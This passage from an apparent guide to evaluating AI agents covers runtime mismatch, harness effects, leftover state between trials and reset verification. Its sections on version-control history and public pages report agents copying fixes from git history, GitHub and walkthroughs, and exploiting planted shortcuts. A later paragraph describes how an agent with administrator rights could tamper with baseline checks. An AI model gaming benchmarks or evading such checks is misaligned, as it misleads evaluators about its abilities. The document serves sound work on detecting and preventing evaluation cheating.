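| | Cap of 80 | Cap of 25 |
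|---|---|---|
| Runtime gap *G* | 0.77 − 0.61 = 0.16 | 0.66 − 0.07 = 0.59 |
| Same difference for the stateless-trained agent | 0.23 − 0.51 = −0.28 | 0.12 − 0.26 = −0.14 |
| Interaction *D* | 0.16 + 0.28 = 0.44 | 0.59 + 0.14 = 0.73 |

The cap moderation is 0.73 − 0.44 = 0.29. The paper's first gap is 0.15 because it is calculated from the unrounded means. Each printed mean can be off by up to 0.005, and *T* combines eight of them, so *T* calculated from the table can be off by up to 0.04.

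The 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.46 to 0.71 at a cap of 25, and from 0.00 to 0.32 at a cap of 80. The loss is therefore clearly large at the lower cap but could be close to zero at the higher one.

*T* alone understates how much the persistent-trained agent's gap grew. That gap grew by more than 0.4, but the stateless-trained agent's gap shrank from 0.28 to 0.14, which lowers *T*. Part of that shrinkage may reflect low scores, since a score of 0.26 can't fall much further. Reporting all eight means is safer than reporting only *T*.

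### Why the agent starts again

Suppose there are 60 items and a cap of 25 calls. The agent writes a loop that lists the items and inspects each one. Listing takes one call, which leaves 24 for inspections.

| Turn | Persistent runtime | Stateless runtime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists items, inspects 1 to 24 | Lists items, inspects 1 to 24 |
| 2 | Inspects 25 to 49 | Lists items, inspects 1 to 24 again |
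| 3 | Inspects 50 to 60, starts choosing | Lists items, inspects 1 to 24 again |

In the stateless runtime, the reset after every turn erases the partial table. The agent trained in the persistent runtime then restarts its loop, and the cap stops it at the same place.

The recorded trials fit this account closely. With a cap of 25 turns, the mismatched agent made 681 inspections per trial but reached only 25.7 different items, so 96% were repeats. It requested the item list 30.8 times per trial and ran out of turns in 23 of 25 trials. In the persistent runtime, with the same cap, the same agent needed 13.2 turns on average. Quadrupling the cap did not solve the mismatched agent's problem within the context limits the researchers tested.

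The persistent-trained agent could have escaped the loop. If the action printed its results before the cap stopped it, they remained in the transcript, and the agent could have copied them into its next script and continued from item 25. The stateless traces show this kind of recovery. But the persistent-trained agent had learned to keep its record in variables, and when they were gone, it almost always repeated the tool calls.

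Items the mismatched agent didn't inspect explain only a small part of its low score. Most of the loss came after inspection, when the agent should have worked out which classes were allowed and filled the bag. The best selection from the items it inspected was worth 0.71 of the optimum, compared with 0.83 for the matched agent. But it achieved only 0.09 of that available value, while the matched agent achieved 0.80 of its own. Multiplying the two figures for each agent gives roughly the scores in the first table (0.71 × 0.09 ≈ 0.06 and 0.83 × 0.80 ≈ 0.66).

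### When a mismatch causes a collapse

Across all three task families, May and colleagues found that tightening the cap made quality collapse under a mismatch only when the cap interrupted an action the agent meant to finish, and the matched agent could resume from its surviving variables while the mismatched agent started again.

A cap of 80 calls per turn does not meet the first condition in Opaque Knapsack, because a sweep takes only about 60 calls and fits into one turn. The mismatched agent can then rebuild its table in a single action, though it uses more tokens to do so. The second condition matters because a cap can also hurt the matched agent. If neither agent can continue after an interruption, both lose quality and the gap between them stays small.

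Navigation and Rule Diagnosis served as smaller control tasks. In both, the agent revises its record as feedback arrives, whereas in Opaque Knapsack it can collect everything in one long loop. An agent that tests one door and reads the result before planning its next move may never reach a cap of 25 calls per action, even if the whole task takes 50 calls. The total number of calls a task needs is therefore a poor guide to whether a cap will matter, so the evaluator has to count how often actions reach it.

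In one intervention, preserving the variables recovered only 17% of the gap. The agent must also know how to resume from them, by checking what the interrupted loop completed and starting a new loop from there.

### Replications and limits

The gap grew at the lower cap for all three training seeds, in a second independent run of the evaluation, and with two other base models. A single odd training run is therefore unlikely to have caused the collapse, although the repeats with extra seeds covered only the first 8 of the 25 instances.

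The evaluation ran each task once per condition, with some randomness in the model's output. The intervals reflect differences between tasks but don't separately estimate how much the score on a single task would vary between runs.

The prompt is a more serious complication because it changed with the runtime. Each agent received instructions, a status banner and worked examples that correctly described its current runtime, so the gap measures the combined effect of the runtime and the prompt. Comparisons between the two agents have a further problem, because the stateless traces were about 2.3 times as long as the persistent ones. Comparisons between caps avoid both problems because the agent, prompt and runtime stay the same, which makes the fall from 0.61 to 0.07 the best-controlled result in the study.

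These agents are all small models, each trained on a single family of tasks. A large general model, trained on many kinds of interface, may switch strategy more easily.

### What changed since the first version

In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, May and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between matched and mismatched agents. They used the same base model and task in both versions, but several settings differed.

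| | March 2026 | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Items per instance | 25 to 40 (easy), 80 to 120 (hard) | 40 to 65 |
| Instances per condition | 100 easy, 100 hard | 25 |
| Per-turn cap | One setting throughout | 25 and 80 |
| Persistent-trained agent, matched | 0.81 easy, 0.75 hard | 0.66 and 0.77 |
| Persistent-trained agent, stateless runtime | 0.82 easy, 0.68 hard | 0.07 and 0.61 |

The March results look like the current results at the higher cap. On hard instances, the persistent-trained agent lost 7 points in the stateless runtime (not significant, *p* = 0.19), while its token use rose from about 18,600 to 67,900. Its trials there lasted about 7 steps, far below the limit of 40 turns. Of the 86 hard trials in which it missed the optimum, only 10 ended because it ran out of turns or context, compared with 23 of 25 in the later test at a cap of 25 turns. The cap seems to have rarely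 stopped the agent in March, so the mismatch mainly added computation.

The cap can't explain everything that changed. In the March version, the stateless-trained agent did about as well in the persistent runtime as in the stateless one, scoring 0.81 against 0.82 on easy instances and 0.72 against 0.68 on hard ones. In the current version, it loses more than half its score in the persistent runtime, even at a cap of 80. The instances and training traces also changed between versions, and either could be responsible.

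The March version also has more detailed evidence on how the agents handled state. In the persistent runtime, the stateless-trained agent imported its libraries again on every step and never reused a variable from an earlier turn. It used about 54,700 tokens on hard instances, almost three times as many as the persistent-trained agent in the same runtime. The March version calls the overhead of rebuilding state the "amnesia tax", and here the agent incurred it even though the persistent runtime made rebuilding unnecessary.

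Token counts alone did not show what an agent was doing. On hard instances, the stateless-trained agent in its own runtime and the persistent-trained agent in the stateless runtime both used about 67,900 tokens. The stateless-trained agent rebuilt its data on each turn and had no missing-variable errors. The persistent-trained agent had such errors in about 80% of its trials, even though every observation included a list of existing variables, which was empty. Such a status line is easy to add to a harness, but these trials show that a small agent with a strong habit may ignore it.

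The first version attributes the persistent-trained agent's long chains of errors to the mismatch between training and runtime, but its own counts only partly support this. The agent had such chains in 49 of its 100 trials in the stateless runtime, but also in 34 of its trials in the persistent runtime. The stateless-trained agent had one such trial in one runtime and none in the other. Persistent training seems to have produced a less stable agent, and the unfamiliar runtime made the instability worse.

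### Evidence from larger models

Studies of frontier models usually compare whole harnesses. Claude Code and Codex differ in their prompts, tools, retry rules and handling of long histories, so a difference in score between them can't be attributed to variable persistence alone. These studies do show how much changing the harness can affect scores.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results for the same model in different harnesses, including one leaderboard where a single model's score varied by nearly 48 points. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares submissions to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. The submitters chose their own settings, so the comparison is observational. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) ran models in four harnesses on long workflows that involve several languages.

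| Model and benchmark | Lowest score | Highest score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% (standard harness) | 55.4% (Claude Code) | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 76.4% (Meta-Harness) | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| GPT-5, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 49.6% (Codex CLI) | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
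| Claude Opus 4.8, PolyWorkBench | 69.8% (Codex) | 92.3% (Claude Code) | *PolyWorkBench* |

A vendor's own harness is not always the best one for its model. Claude Code gave Opus 4.8 its highest score on one benchmark and Opus 4.6 its lowest on another. GPT-5 did worst in mini-SWE-agent, which uses stateless calls, but that harness also differs from Codex CLI in other ways.

Researchers disagree on which models are most sensitive to the harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tests combinations of models and harnesses on realistic workflows. According to *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), it found that weaker models depend more on the harness. In *PolyWorkBench*, though, Opus 4.8's score varied by 22.5 points across harnesses, while GLM-5.1's varied by less than one. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) argues that sensitivity doesn't rise or fall steadily with a model's capability. So an evaluator can't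 assume that a change of runtime won't affect a stronger model.

Changing the harness can affect an agent's score about as much as changing the model. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites Claw-SWE-Bench, a comparison on software tasks in which the choice of harness changed scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. *Finding the Right Fit* cites another analysis, in which models differed more than harnesses did.

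Some apparent harness effects are small enough to be noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed only the harness on 15 customer-service tasks, and GPT-4o's success rate changed by 0.267 (four tasks), compared with single-trial noise of 0.133 (two tasks). *BAITBENCH* (2026) measures how often agents exploit shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks. When it moved two models from their native harnesses to a shared one, GPT-5.4's rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%, but neither change was significant.

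*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on compliance with banking rules in five harnesses. The harness had a significant effect on two models and no detectable effect on another. qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first in the harness where a reviewer checked its work and last in the one where it had to search for the bank's policy. Models with adjacent ranks had overlapping scores, so the ranking is uncertain, but evaluating qwen3.8-flash-next in either harness alone would have given a very different impression of it.

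### Closer evidence on training and deployment

*CoTrace* (2026) comes closer to a test of runtime transfer, because it follows a model through training and then changes the harness. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks, the base model solved 34.7% of tasks in the mini-SWE-agent harness. After supervised fine-tuning, it solved 24.7% in mini-SWE-agent but 35.0% in the harness that the researchers had developed alongside the training. In that second harness, the fine-tuned model stopped without submitting a repair on 64 tasks, down from 155 in mini-SWE-agent. The mini-SWE-agent results alone would suggest that training had damaged the model.

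Much of the apparent damage was thus a failure to finish in an unfamiliar harness, as with the Knapsack agent that inspected enough items and never filled its bag. But every version of the model improved in its developed harness, so some of the gain probably came from a better harness rather than the match with training.

Some skills do transfer. *DCAS* (2026) trained agents on transcripts that included planning and found that the benefit carried over to newer versions of the same harness and to harnesses the model had never seen. A plan is text in the prompt, so it survives any interpreter reset, which may be one reason planning transfers better than a habit of storing tables in variables.

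Other researchers now train directly for transfer. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model in many harness configurations, then tests it on combinations not used in training and on outside products. *Harness-S* (2026) trains one model using several related harnesses. The model still outscored models trained with other methods when the researchers moved it to Claude Code and OpenClaw without further training, but it scored lower there than in its original harness. By analogy, a developer could mix persistent and stateless traces in one training set. None of the four conditions in the Knapsack experiment used an agent trained this way, so the effect of mixed training on the collapse remains untested.

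### How to run the test

An evaluator can test runtime transfer with a modest extension of an ordinary evaluation.

1. Write down the runtime contract behind the training traces and the one in the deployment harness. For a commercial model the first is usually unknown. The evaluator can then still measure the gap between two runtimes, but can't attribute it to training.
2. Choose tasks in which later actions need a record of earlier results. The agent must be able to solve them under both contracts, and the score should give no credit for repeating a call.
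3. Run a pilot with a high cap and log how many tool calls each action makes. Set the low cap so that it would interrupt a good share of those actions, and include the cap that the agent will face in use.
4. Run the same tasks under both contracts at each cap. Start every trial from the same state, and keep the limits on turns, context and time unchanged.
5. Describe the runtime correctly in the prompt, then repeat part of the test with the old description left in place. This helps to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the interpreter. It also copies a likely accident, in which someone replaces the interpreter and forgets to update the instructions.
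6. If the team trains its own agents, train a second one under the other contract. Only then can it calculate the interaction and the cap moderation.

The number of tasks needed depends on how small a loss the evaluation must detect. With 25 tasks, the interval around the gap at a cap of 80 extended about 0.16 in each direction. This margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so about 100 tasks would halve it to 0.08. Running each task several times would also show how much an agent's results vary under identical conditions.

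May and colleagues recommend reporting the runtime contract, the per-turn cap and the trial length together, and reporting cost alongside quality. Their results suggest reporting some other details as well.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Mean score in every condition, with intervals | A single difference can hide a fall in both agents |
| Tokens per trial | Rebuilding may cost several times as much without lowering the score |
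| Share of actions that reach the cap | A cap that never interrupts an action tests nothing |
| Total calls and different items reached | Repeated calls reveal an agent that keeps starting again |
| Missing-variable errors per trial | They separate reliance on lost state from deliberate rebuilding |
| Model calls attempted and actions executed | Failed or rejected calls also use up turns |
| Trials that ended at a limit, and which limit | An agent that ran out of turns needs a different remedy from one that chose badly |

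If the score holds at the high cap but drops sharply at the low one, raising the cap is the easiest fix, provided the tools can handle the extra load. If the cap has to stay, the developer can switch to the contract the agent was trained on, or have the harness save each tool result to a file and give the agent code that reads the file before making new calls. Saving results to a file needs its own test, because an agent that ignored an empty list of variables may also ignore a full file.

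## Starting every trial from the same state

An agent can save tool results to a file so that it can resume after an interruption. If the file is still there when the next trial begins, the next agent can read it, and its score then partly reflects the earlier agent's work. Leftover state is anything remaining from an earlier trial, or from building the task, that can inform or disrupt a later trial.

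The remedy for leftover state depends on who left it. State from earlier trials is absent from the first trial and accumulates afterwards, so a complete reset removes it. But a reset restores anything the task's builders left behind, so that state is present in every trial.

| Route | Left by earlier trials | Left by the task's builders |
|---|---|---|
| Files, caches and processes | Result files, downloaded packages, a server that is still running | Solutions in configuration files, hidden tests in a readable folder |
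| Version-control history | Commits from an earlier attempt | The commit that fixed the bug |
| Services and accounts | Orders, messages, changed settings | Records that the grader will use later |
| Agent memory | Notes and summaries from solved tasks | Instruction files with worked answers |
| Public web | Pages that earlier searches or posts created | Published fixes and walkthroughs |

Builders rarely publish the fixes and walkthroughs themselves, but they choose the task and decide whether the agent can reach the web.

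### Files, caches and processes

A result file left over from an earlier trial can let an agent pass without doing anything, like the old reservation in the flight-booking example. *Gym-Anything* (2026), a system that turns ordinary software into test environments for agents, guards against this with a checklist for the starting state. The checklist requires that no result files remain from earlier runs, that the data files are not empty, and that the setup records when the task started. A grader can then reject any output that predates the start time.

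Caches are harder to notice. If one trial downloads a large package, the next may install it from the cache in seconds, leaving more time for the task. In a live engineering repository, an agent may also find an earlier repair in the working directory, the shell history or another agent's scratch folder, according to *AgenticECO* (2026), which tests agents on repairs to chip designs.

A process can also outlive its trial. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), agents build a program in one environment, and the benchmark tests it in a second environment at the same network address. A background process that survived the building phase could use that address to reach the test data, so the benchmark stops the agent's container before starting the second environment.

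Benchmark builders usually leave answers behind by accident. Cybench is a set of hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret string, or flag. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, discovered that agents had found one flag in a task's configuration file. KernelBench, which tests agents on code for graphics processors, left the correct results in the processor's memory. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) explains that a program could obtain them by reading past the end of its own data.

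*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) audited 147 environments while training agents in them, and found several that kept the hidden tests where the agent could read them. These environments now copy the tests into a random folder when the agent submits its work and delete them afterwards.

### Version-control history

Git, the version-control system behind most coding tasks, stores each saved version of a project as a commit. Deleting a file from the working folder doesn't remove it from earlier commits, and an agent with a shell can list those commits with one command. If trials share a repository, a commit from a successful trial gives the next agent a finished solution. Anthropic saw this in some internal evaluations, where Claude did better than it should have on certain tasks because it had read the git history of previous trials.

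In SWE-bench Verified, the starting state itself could contain the answer. Each task starts from a real project as it stood before someone fixed a bug. The SWE-bench team tried to remove all later commits, but its code missed some, so an agent could look up how the project had changed after that date. According to NIST, users of the benchmark discovered in 2025 that agents were doing this. CAISI then searched its own logs and found that Claude Opus 4 had opened later commits in some trials, though never the one with the fix it needed. SWE-bench has since removed the later history from its images.

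Other collections of coding tasks had the same weakness. Zarov and colleagues found that in 519 of the 2,698 tasks in the MiMo coding environment, about a fifth, the finished implementation was still on the repository's main branch. SWE-Gym and OpenSWE copied each project's whole history, including the later fix. SWE-smith creates tasks by inserting bugs into working code, but it left the bugs uncommitted, so `git diff` showed them and `git checkout` removed them.

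Zarov and colleagues now rebuild each repository so that agents can't reach anything after the task's own commit through a branch, a tag or git's reflog. After this change, agents turned to the network instead. In one audit, they downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 OpenSWE sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

How much such access raises a score depends heavily on the model. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports tests by Cursor, which sells a coding agent. Cursor replaced each repository's history with a single commit, limited the network to package downloads, and reran two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.3% before the change and 76.1% after it, while Opus 4.8 fell from 91.2% to 82.0%. The newer model's apparent improvement therefore shrank from about 15 points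 to 6. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

These falls reflect the combined effect of both restrictions, including the loss of any legitimate use of the web, so they do not measure copying alone. Cursor's images also predated SWE-bench's repair. The web probably mattered more than the git history, because an automated review of 731 Opus 4.8 trials found that the agent had located the published fix online in 57% of them and searched the git history for it in 9%.

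CAISI's figures from 2025 are far lower. It found that models succeeded by using online solutions in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs, and by using newer code versions in at least 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs. Most of those models were older and less resourceful. A leak that had little effect on scores for years can therefore start to raise them when a new model arrives, even if the benchmark hasn't changed.

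### Services, accounts and agent memory

Starting a fresh container doesn't reset services outside it, so an order or forum post made on a WebArena site in one trial is still there in the next. *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026) runs related web tasks in three rounds and restores the sites between rounds so that changes don't carry over. Within a round, changes from one task remain for the tasks that follow.

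Some harnesses also save notes or past solutions for later use, and deleting the agent's files doesn't clear this memory. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) controlled files and memory separately while running a Qwen model in three harnesses on AIME 26, a set of competition mathematics problems. The agent kept its memory across attempts at the same problem, kept it across different problems, or started with memory from the previous year's problems. In all three arrangements, memory improved the results in OpenCode and worsened them in OpenClaw and ZeroClaw. The agents with memory also received instructions to use it, which may explain part of the difference. An evaluator who forgets to clear an agent's memory therefore can't assume the error favours the agent.

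Automatic retries can hide this kind of carryover. If an attempt crashes after writing to memory, the retry starts with notes from the failed attempt. When attempts update a shared memory, Zhou and colleagues therefore run them one at a time and do not retry them automatically.

Tools can carry state too. In an example from *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, one agent registers a data-cleaning tool that writes dates in its preferred format. Another agent later calls a tool of the same name and gets dates in a format it did not expect, but an ordinary log shows only a successful call.

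### Pages on the public web

BrowseComp tests agents on facts that are hard to find online. When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on it, some shopping sites turned the agents' search queries into lasting pages that search engines could index. The page addresses contained earlier agents' search terms and guesses, and later agents came across them. One agent worked out that several others had already searched for the same puzzle. Even without the answer, such a page can help a later agent by showing how an earlier one broke the problem down.

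Evaluators can't remove these pages by resetting their own environment, and every new run can add more. The known effect on scores is small so far. After improving its check for unintended solutions of all kinds, Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's best single-agent score on BrowseComp from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a multi-agent setup, it reran 11 flagged problems with the leaks blocked, and the agents still solved 8. Later runs of one of the UK AI Security Institute's security evaluations also found and used what an earlier run had left, according to the institute's 2026 *Incident Report*.

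Published solutions affect even the first trial. CAISI found that GPT-5 and o3 looked up walkthroughs of Cybench challenges. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 read newer versions of a library to see how someone else had fixed the bug.

### How leftover state changes a score

Suppose an agent solves a task in 40% of trials from a clean start, and in 90% of trials once it can read a solution from an earlier success. An evaluator runs five trials in the same environment without a reset. The chance that trial *k* starts with no solution to read is 0.6<sup>*k*−1</sup>, because every earlier trial must have failed. Its chance of success is therefore

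0.4 × 0.6<sup>*k*−1</sup> + 0.9 × (1 − 0.6<sup>*k*−1</sup>) = 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6<sup>*k*−1</sup>

| Trial | Chance of no solution to read | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 4 | 22% | 79% |
| 5 | 13% | 84% |

The five trials average about 67%, although the agent is no better than before. If the evaluator then runs a second, equally capable agent in that environment, its five trials average 88%. The second agent appears to beat the first by 21 points only because it ran second.

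Leftover state can also lower the score. Suppose the agent cannot read earlier solutions, but each working trial has a 20% chance of leaving a server running on a network port the task needs, which makes every later trial fail. The chance of success falls from 40% in the first trial to 16% in the fifth, averaging 27%. Anthropic names leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources as causes of such shared failures. An evaluator who sees several trials fail in the same way may mistake a single infrastructure fault for strong evidence that the agent is weak.

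Both effects can occur in the same evaluation and partly cancel out, so a plausible average is no proof of a clean environment.

### What each kind of reset covers

| Method | What it removes | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting files | Known outputs and temporary files | Keeping the list of files up to date | Git history, processes, services, agent memory |
| Fresh container | Files and processes inside the old container | Startup and reinstallation | Shared folders, outside services, memory in the harness |
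| Virtual-machine snapshot | Changes to the whole machine, including services on it | Storage and restart time | Outside accounts, flaws in the snapshot |
| Separate namespaces | Collisions between records in a shared service | Changes to the service or the task | Shared limits and global settings |
| Verified reset | Everything that it restores and checks | Time to wait and compare | Anything outside the check |
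| No internet access | Contact with public pages and outside accounts | Some tasks need packages or documentation | Everything already on the machine |

*LegacyWorld* (2026), which tests agents on older Windows software, uses a form of the snapshot method. Each run starts in a fresh virtual machine from a fixed base image, and a temporary layer on top of the image stores all changes. The benchmark discards this layer after grading.

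A namespace gives each trial its own part of a shared service, for instance by adding the trial's number to every record's name. This usually takes fewer resources than running a separate copy of the service for each trial, but trials can still compete for the same connections, and service-wide settings affect all of them.

*When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) compares these options using fixed tool calls instead of a live model, so that only the treatment of shared state could change the result. Run A sent a service a request to change a value. Run B then started with fresh task files and passed if the service still held B's starting value. When the two runs shared the service's state, A's change made B fail in 150 of 200 pairs. No pair failed this way with namespaces or with a verified reset, which waited until A's change could no longer take effect, restored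 the value, and checked it before B began. Because the researchers chose the timing, the result shows how one run can affect the next but doesn't estimate how often this happens in real benchmarks.

Published benchmark descriptions often don't explain how resets are verified. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documentation of ten agent benchmarks and found that eight specify what they reset or deliberately keep, but only three give explicit evidence for treating runs as separate. The other seven don't fully explain which resources the reset covers or how anyone confirms that it worked. A single reviewer classified the documentation, and the benchmarks may have undocumented safeguards.

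Resets can be slow, but better engineering may make up for the lost time. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) reports that the original code of VisualWebArena, a version of WebArena with visual tasks, took 2 days and 20 hours to run 910 tasks without resets, and 3 days and 18 hours with them. That code tied tasks to particular containers, which made it hard to reset the sites or run several copies. After the researchers rewrote it to allow parallel runs, the same 910 tasks took about 12 hours, including resets.

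Blocking the internet is the only method in the table that deals with public pages, but it can make a task impossible. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a compromise based on how agents used the network, which was mostly to install software packages. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline, but lets agents in cybersecurity evaluations install packages and visit approved sites.

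An approved site may supply the answer. Zarov and colleagues found that the public package server for the Go programming language offers later versions of a task's repository, so they block those addresses before allowing the rest. They enforce these rules outside the container, where the agent can't change them. The setup phase can have wider network access, which the environment removes before the agent's first command.

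Removing the git history also takes away information that real developers use to understand old decisions. If an evaluation should include the skill of using that history, its builders can keep the commits from before the task and remove only the later ones.

### Flaws in the starting image

A reset reproduces the starting image exactly, including any hints that its builders overlooked. Jain describes a task about a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing tool. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq on the machine and failed, because the builders had created the image after the fix came out. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

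File paths can also influence an agent. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) reports a test of which cloud provider agents choose when the prompt doesn't name one. The test ran under the user name `azureuser`, so the name of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, appeared in every file path. The agent chose Azure, and the evaluators couldn't tell whether it usually preferred Azure. In folders with names such as `poc` (for "proof of concept") or `test`, agents skipped authentication and simplified their error handling. The article recommends using neutral paths, such as `/workspace/project`, and recording the operating system and all software versions with each result.

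Before fixing an image for good, the builders should search it as an agent might. For a coding task, three commands reveal most of what git still holds:

```
git log --all --oneline               # commits on any branch or tag
git reflog                            # earlier positions of the current branch
git fsck --unreachable --no-reflogs   # objects that no branch or tag leads to
```

A text search for the flag, or for a distinctive line of the known fix, can find copies in ordinary files. The builders should run the search under the agent's user account, and also as an administrator if the agent can gain administrator rights.

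### Phones and robots

On some devices, a full reset before every trial is too slow. Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, train agents on cloud-hosted Android phones, where a full reset takes several minutes. After each task, their system only returns to the home screen, so files and clipboard contents may carry over. They also fully reset the phones from time to time so that accumulated state doesn't make the tasks trivial. A social media post stays online even after a full reset.

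They regard the remaining disorder as useful preparation for real phones. That is reasonable in training, but in an evaluation it makes scores depend on the order of the tasks. Evaluations also need far fewer trials than training, so a full reset before each trial may be practical even when it isn't in training. If a full reset takes five minutes, 500 trials need about 42 hours of resetting on one phone, but only about two hours on 20 phones in parallel.

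Where a full reset before every trial is still impractical, a reasonable compromise is to do a light cleanup after each trial and a full reset before each block of tasks. Every agent should get the same blocks, with the tasks in random order within each block. Using new accounts for each block helps prevent state stored outside the phone from carrying over. Some benchmarks provide their own cleanup. For example, *One Rollout Is All You Get* reports that MobileWorld has setup and teardown steps that restore the device before every task.

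Beechey and colleagues can also have the agent itself prepare the phone before a task and clean up afterwards. In an evaluation, this would further disadvantage weak agents, because an agent that cleans up badly would start its next trial in a worse state.

Physical equipment can't be restored from a snapshot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that comparable trials with robots depend on a specially engineered reset, and that the reset also determines which failures recur. If an assistant always returns a dropped cup to the same convenient spot, the robot never again faces the position in which it failed.

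### How to test for carryover

Software engineers have long had this problem with automated tests that share state. *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (Hashemi, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of order-dependent test. A victim passes on its own but fails after another test, the polluter, changes state they share. A trial that fails because an old server occupies its port resembles a victim. The other kind, a brittle test, fails on its own but passes after a state-setter prepares what it needs, which resembles a trial that succeeds because of an earlier solution.

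To find such tests, Hashemi and colleagues shuffled the tests of 81 JavaScript projects into up to ten orders and ran each order ten times. They counted a test as order-dependent if it failed in all ten runs of some order. If its results varied within the same order, they attributed this to other sources of randomness. They found 55 order-dependent tests in 10 projects. Shared files caused 13 of them, and simulated components whose settings carried over from one test to another caused the other 42. All of these projects had passed their tests in the default order.

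An agent's results vary even when nothing carries over between trials, so an evaluator has to compare success rates instead of looking for consistent failures. The most direct method is to run a task in a new environment as a control, run it again in an environment where another trial has just finished, and repeat both many times. In the worked example, these success rates would be 40% and 60%. With 100 trials in each condition, the 95% interval around the 20-point difference extends about 14 points either way, which is narrow enough to detect the difference. With ten trials in each, it extends about 43 points either way, which is too wide.

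A cheaper version replaces the model with scripts. One script carries out a known solution, and another does nothing in the next trial. If the idle script passes, the grader is reading the earlier trial's outcome. Zarov and colleagues likewise recommend checking that an agent that does nothing scores about zero. The scripted test can't detect a leftover file that helps only an agent that reads it.

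Evaluators can also check for carryover by running task A before task B in one fresh environment and B before A in another, then comparing each task's success rate when it runs first and when it runs second. Comparing only the totals for the two orders could miss carryover, because running A first may raise B's success rate as much as running B first raises A's. When Casheekar and Tangirala ran B first, the number of affected pairs fell from 150 to 0.

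Timing and intervening tasks can also hide the effect. In the same experiment, A never affected B when A's change took effect immediately, because B's setup then overwrote it. Software testers call a test a cleaner if it runs between a polluter and its victim and happens to restore the shared state (*Reduction of Test Re-runs by Prioritizing Potential Order Dependent Flaky Tests*, 2025). An intervening task in an agent evaluation can do the same by restarting a server or emptying a folder.

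A long list of tasks has too many possible orders to try them all. *On the Use of Mutation in Injecting Test Order-Dependency* (2021) cites a finding that 20 orders are enough to detect most flaky software tests. Agent trials vary more and cost more, so this number is at best a rough guide. A practical design uses several random orders, chosen so that each task appears early in some and late in others.

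The evaluator can also compare the environment with its baseline image after each reset, before the agent starts. This comparison should cover files and their checksums, running processes, open ports, database rows, and Git branches and tags. Some harmless differences are inevitable. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) replays agents' steps in restored environments and compares the outputs after masking timestamps, temporary paths, process numbers and similar values. The researchers used scripted dry runs to fix their 26 masking rules before the first agent run, so that they couldn't explain away a real difference later. If the outputs still differ after masking, they drop the whole trajectory.

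An agent with administrator rights could tamper with the comparison. Zarov and colleagues therefore keep the baseline on a server outside the sandbox and compare the time each file last changed. In their sandbox, an agent can reset a file's modification time but not this change time. The list of files still comes from tools inside the sandbox, so an agent could escape detection by replacing several tools in a coordinated way, though the researchers have not seen this happen. Stopping the machine and reading its disk from outside would remove this weakness.

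These comparisons can't reveal anything the builders left in the environment, because it is the same in every condition. To detect it, the evaluator has to remove the suspected source and measure the score again, as Cursor did with git history and web access.

If a test reveals carryover, the evaluator should repair the reset and rerun the affected trials. Running the tasks in a fixed order would make the results repeatable but leave the bias in place. A fixed order is also fragile, since *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) points out that adding or removing a single test can break a suite that depends on its order.

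## Deciding when a trial is over and which trials count separately

A reset can come too early. Suppose an agent asks a service to change a record, and the trial ends before the service applies the change. The reset restores the old value, and then the late change overwrites it. The finished trial's score can also be wrong, because the grader read the record before the change arrived.

Casheekar and Tangirala distinguish outcome finality from cross-unit separation. Both problems begin at the endpoint, when the harness stops asking the agent for actions. Outcome finality means nothing still running can change the scored result. Cross-unit separation means one trial cannot change another's starting conditions or outcome. A unit is whatever the analysis counts as one observation, usually a single trial.

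### One delayed write

Suppose the task is to change a customer's delivery address. The agent sends the request, the database service returns "accepted", and the agent reports that it has finished. The service writes the new address 100 milliseconds later. The next trial uses the same customer and should start with the old address.

| | Grader reads the database at once | Grader waits for the write |
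|---|---|---|
| **Both trials share one record** | Neither condition holds | Finality only |
| **Each trial has its own copy** | Separation only | Both conditions hold |

If the grader waits for the change to finish but the trials share the record, it correctly finds the new address, but the next trial starts with the address already changed. Giving each trial its own copy of the record prevents this, but a grader that reads the copy immediately will record a failure for a change that succeeds a moment later.

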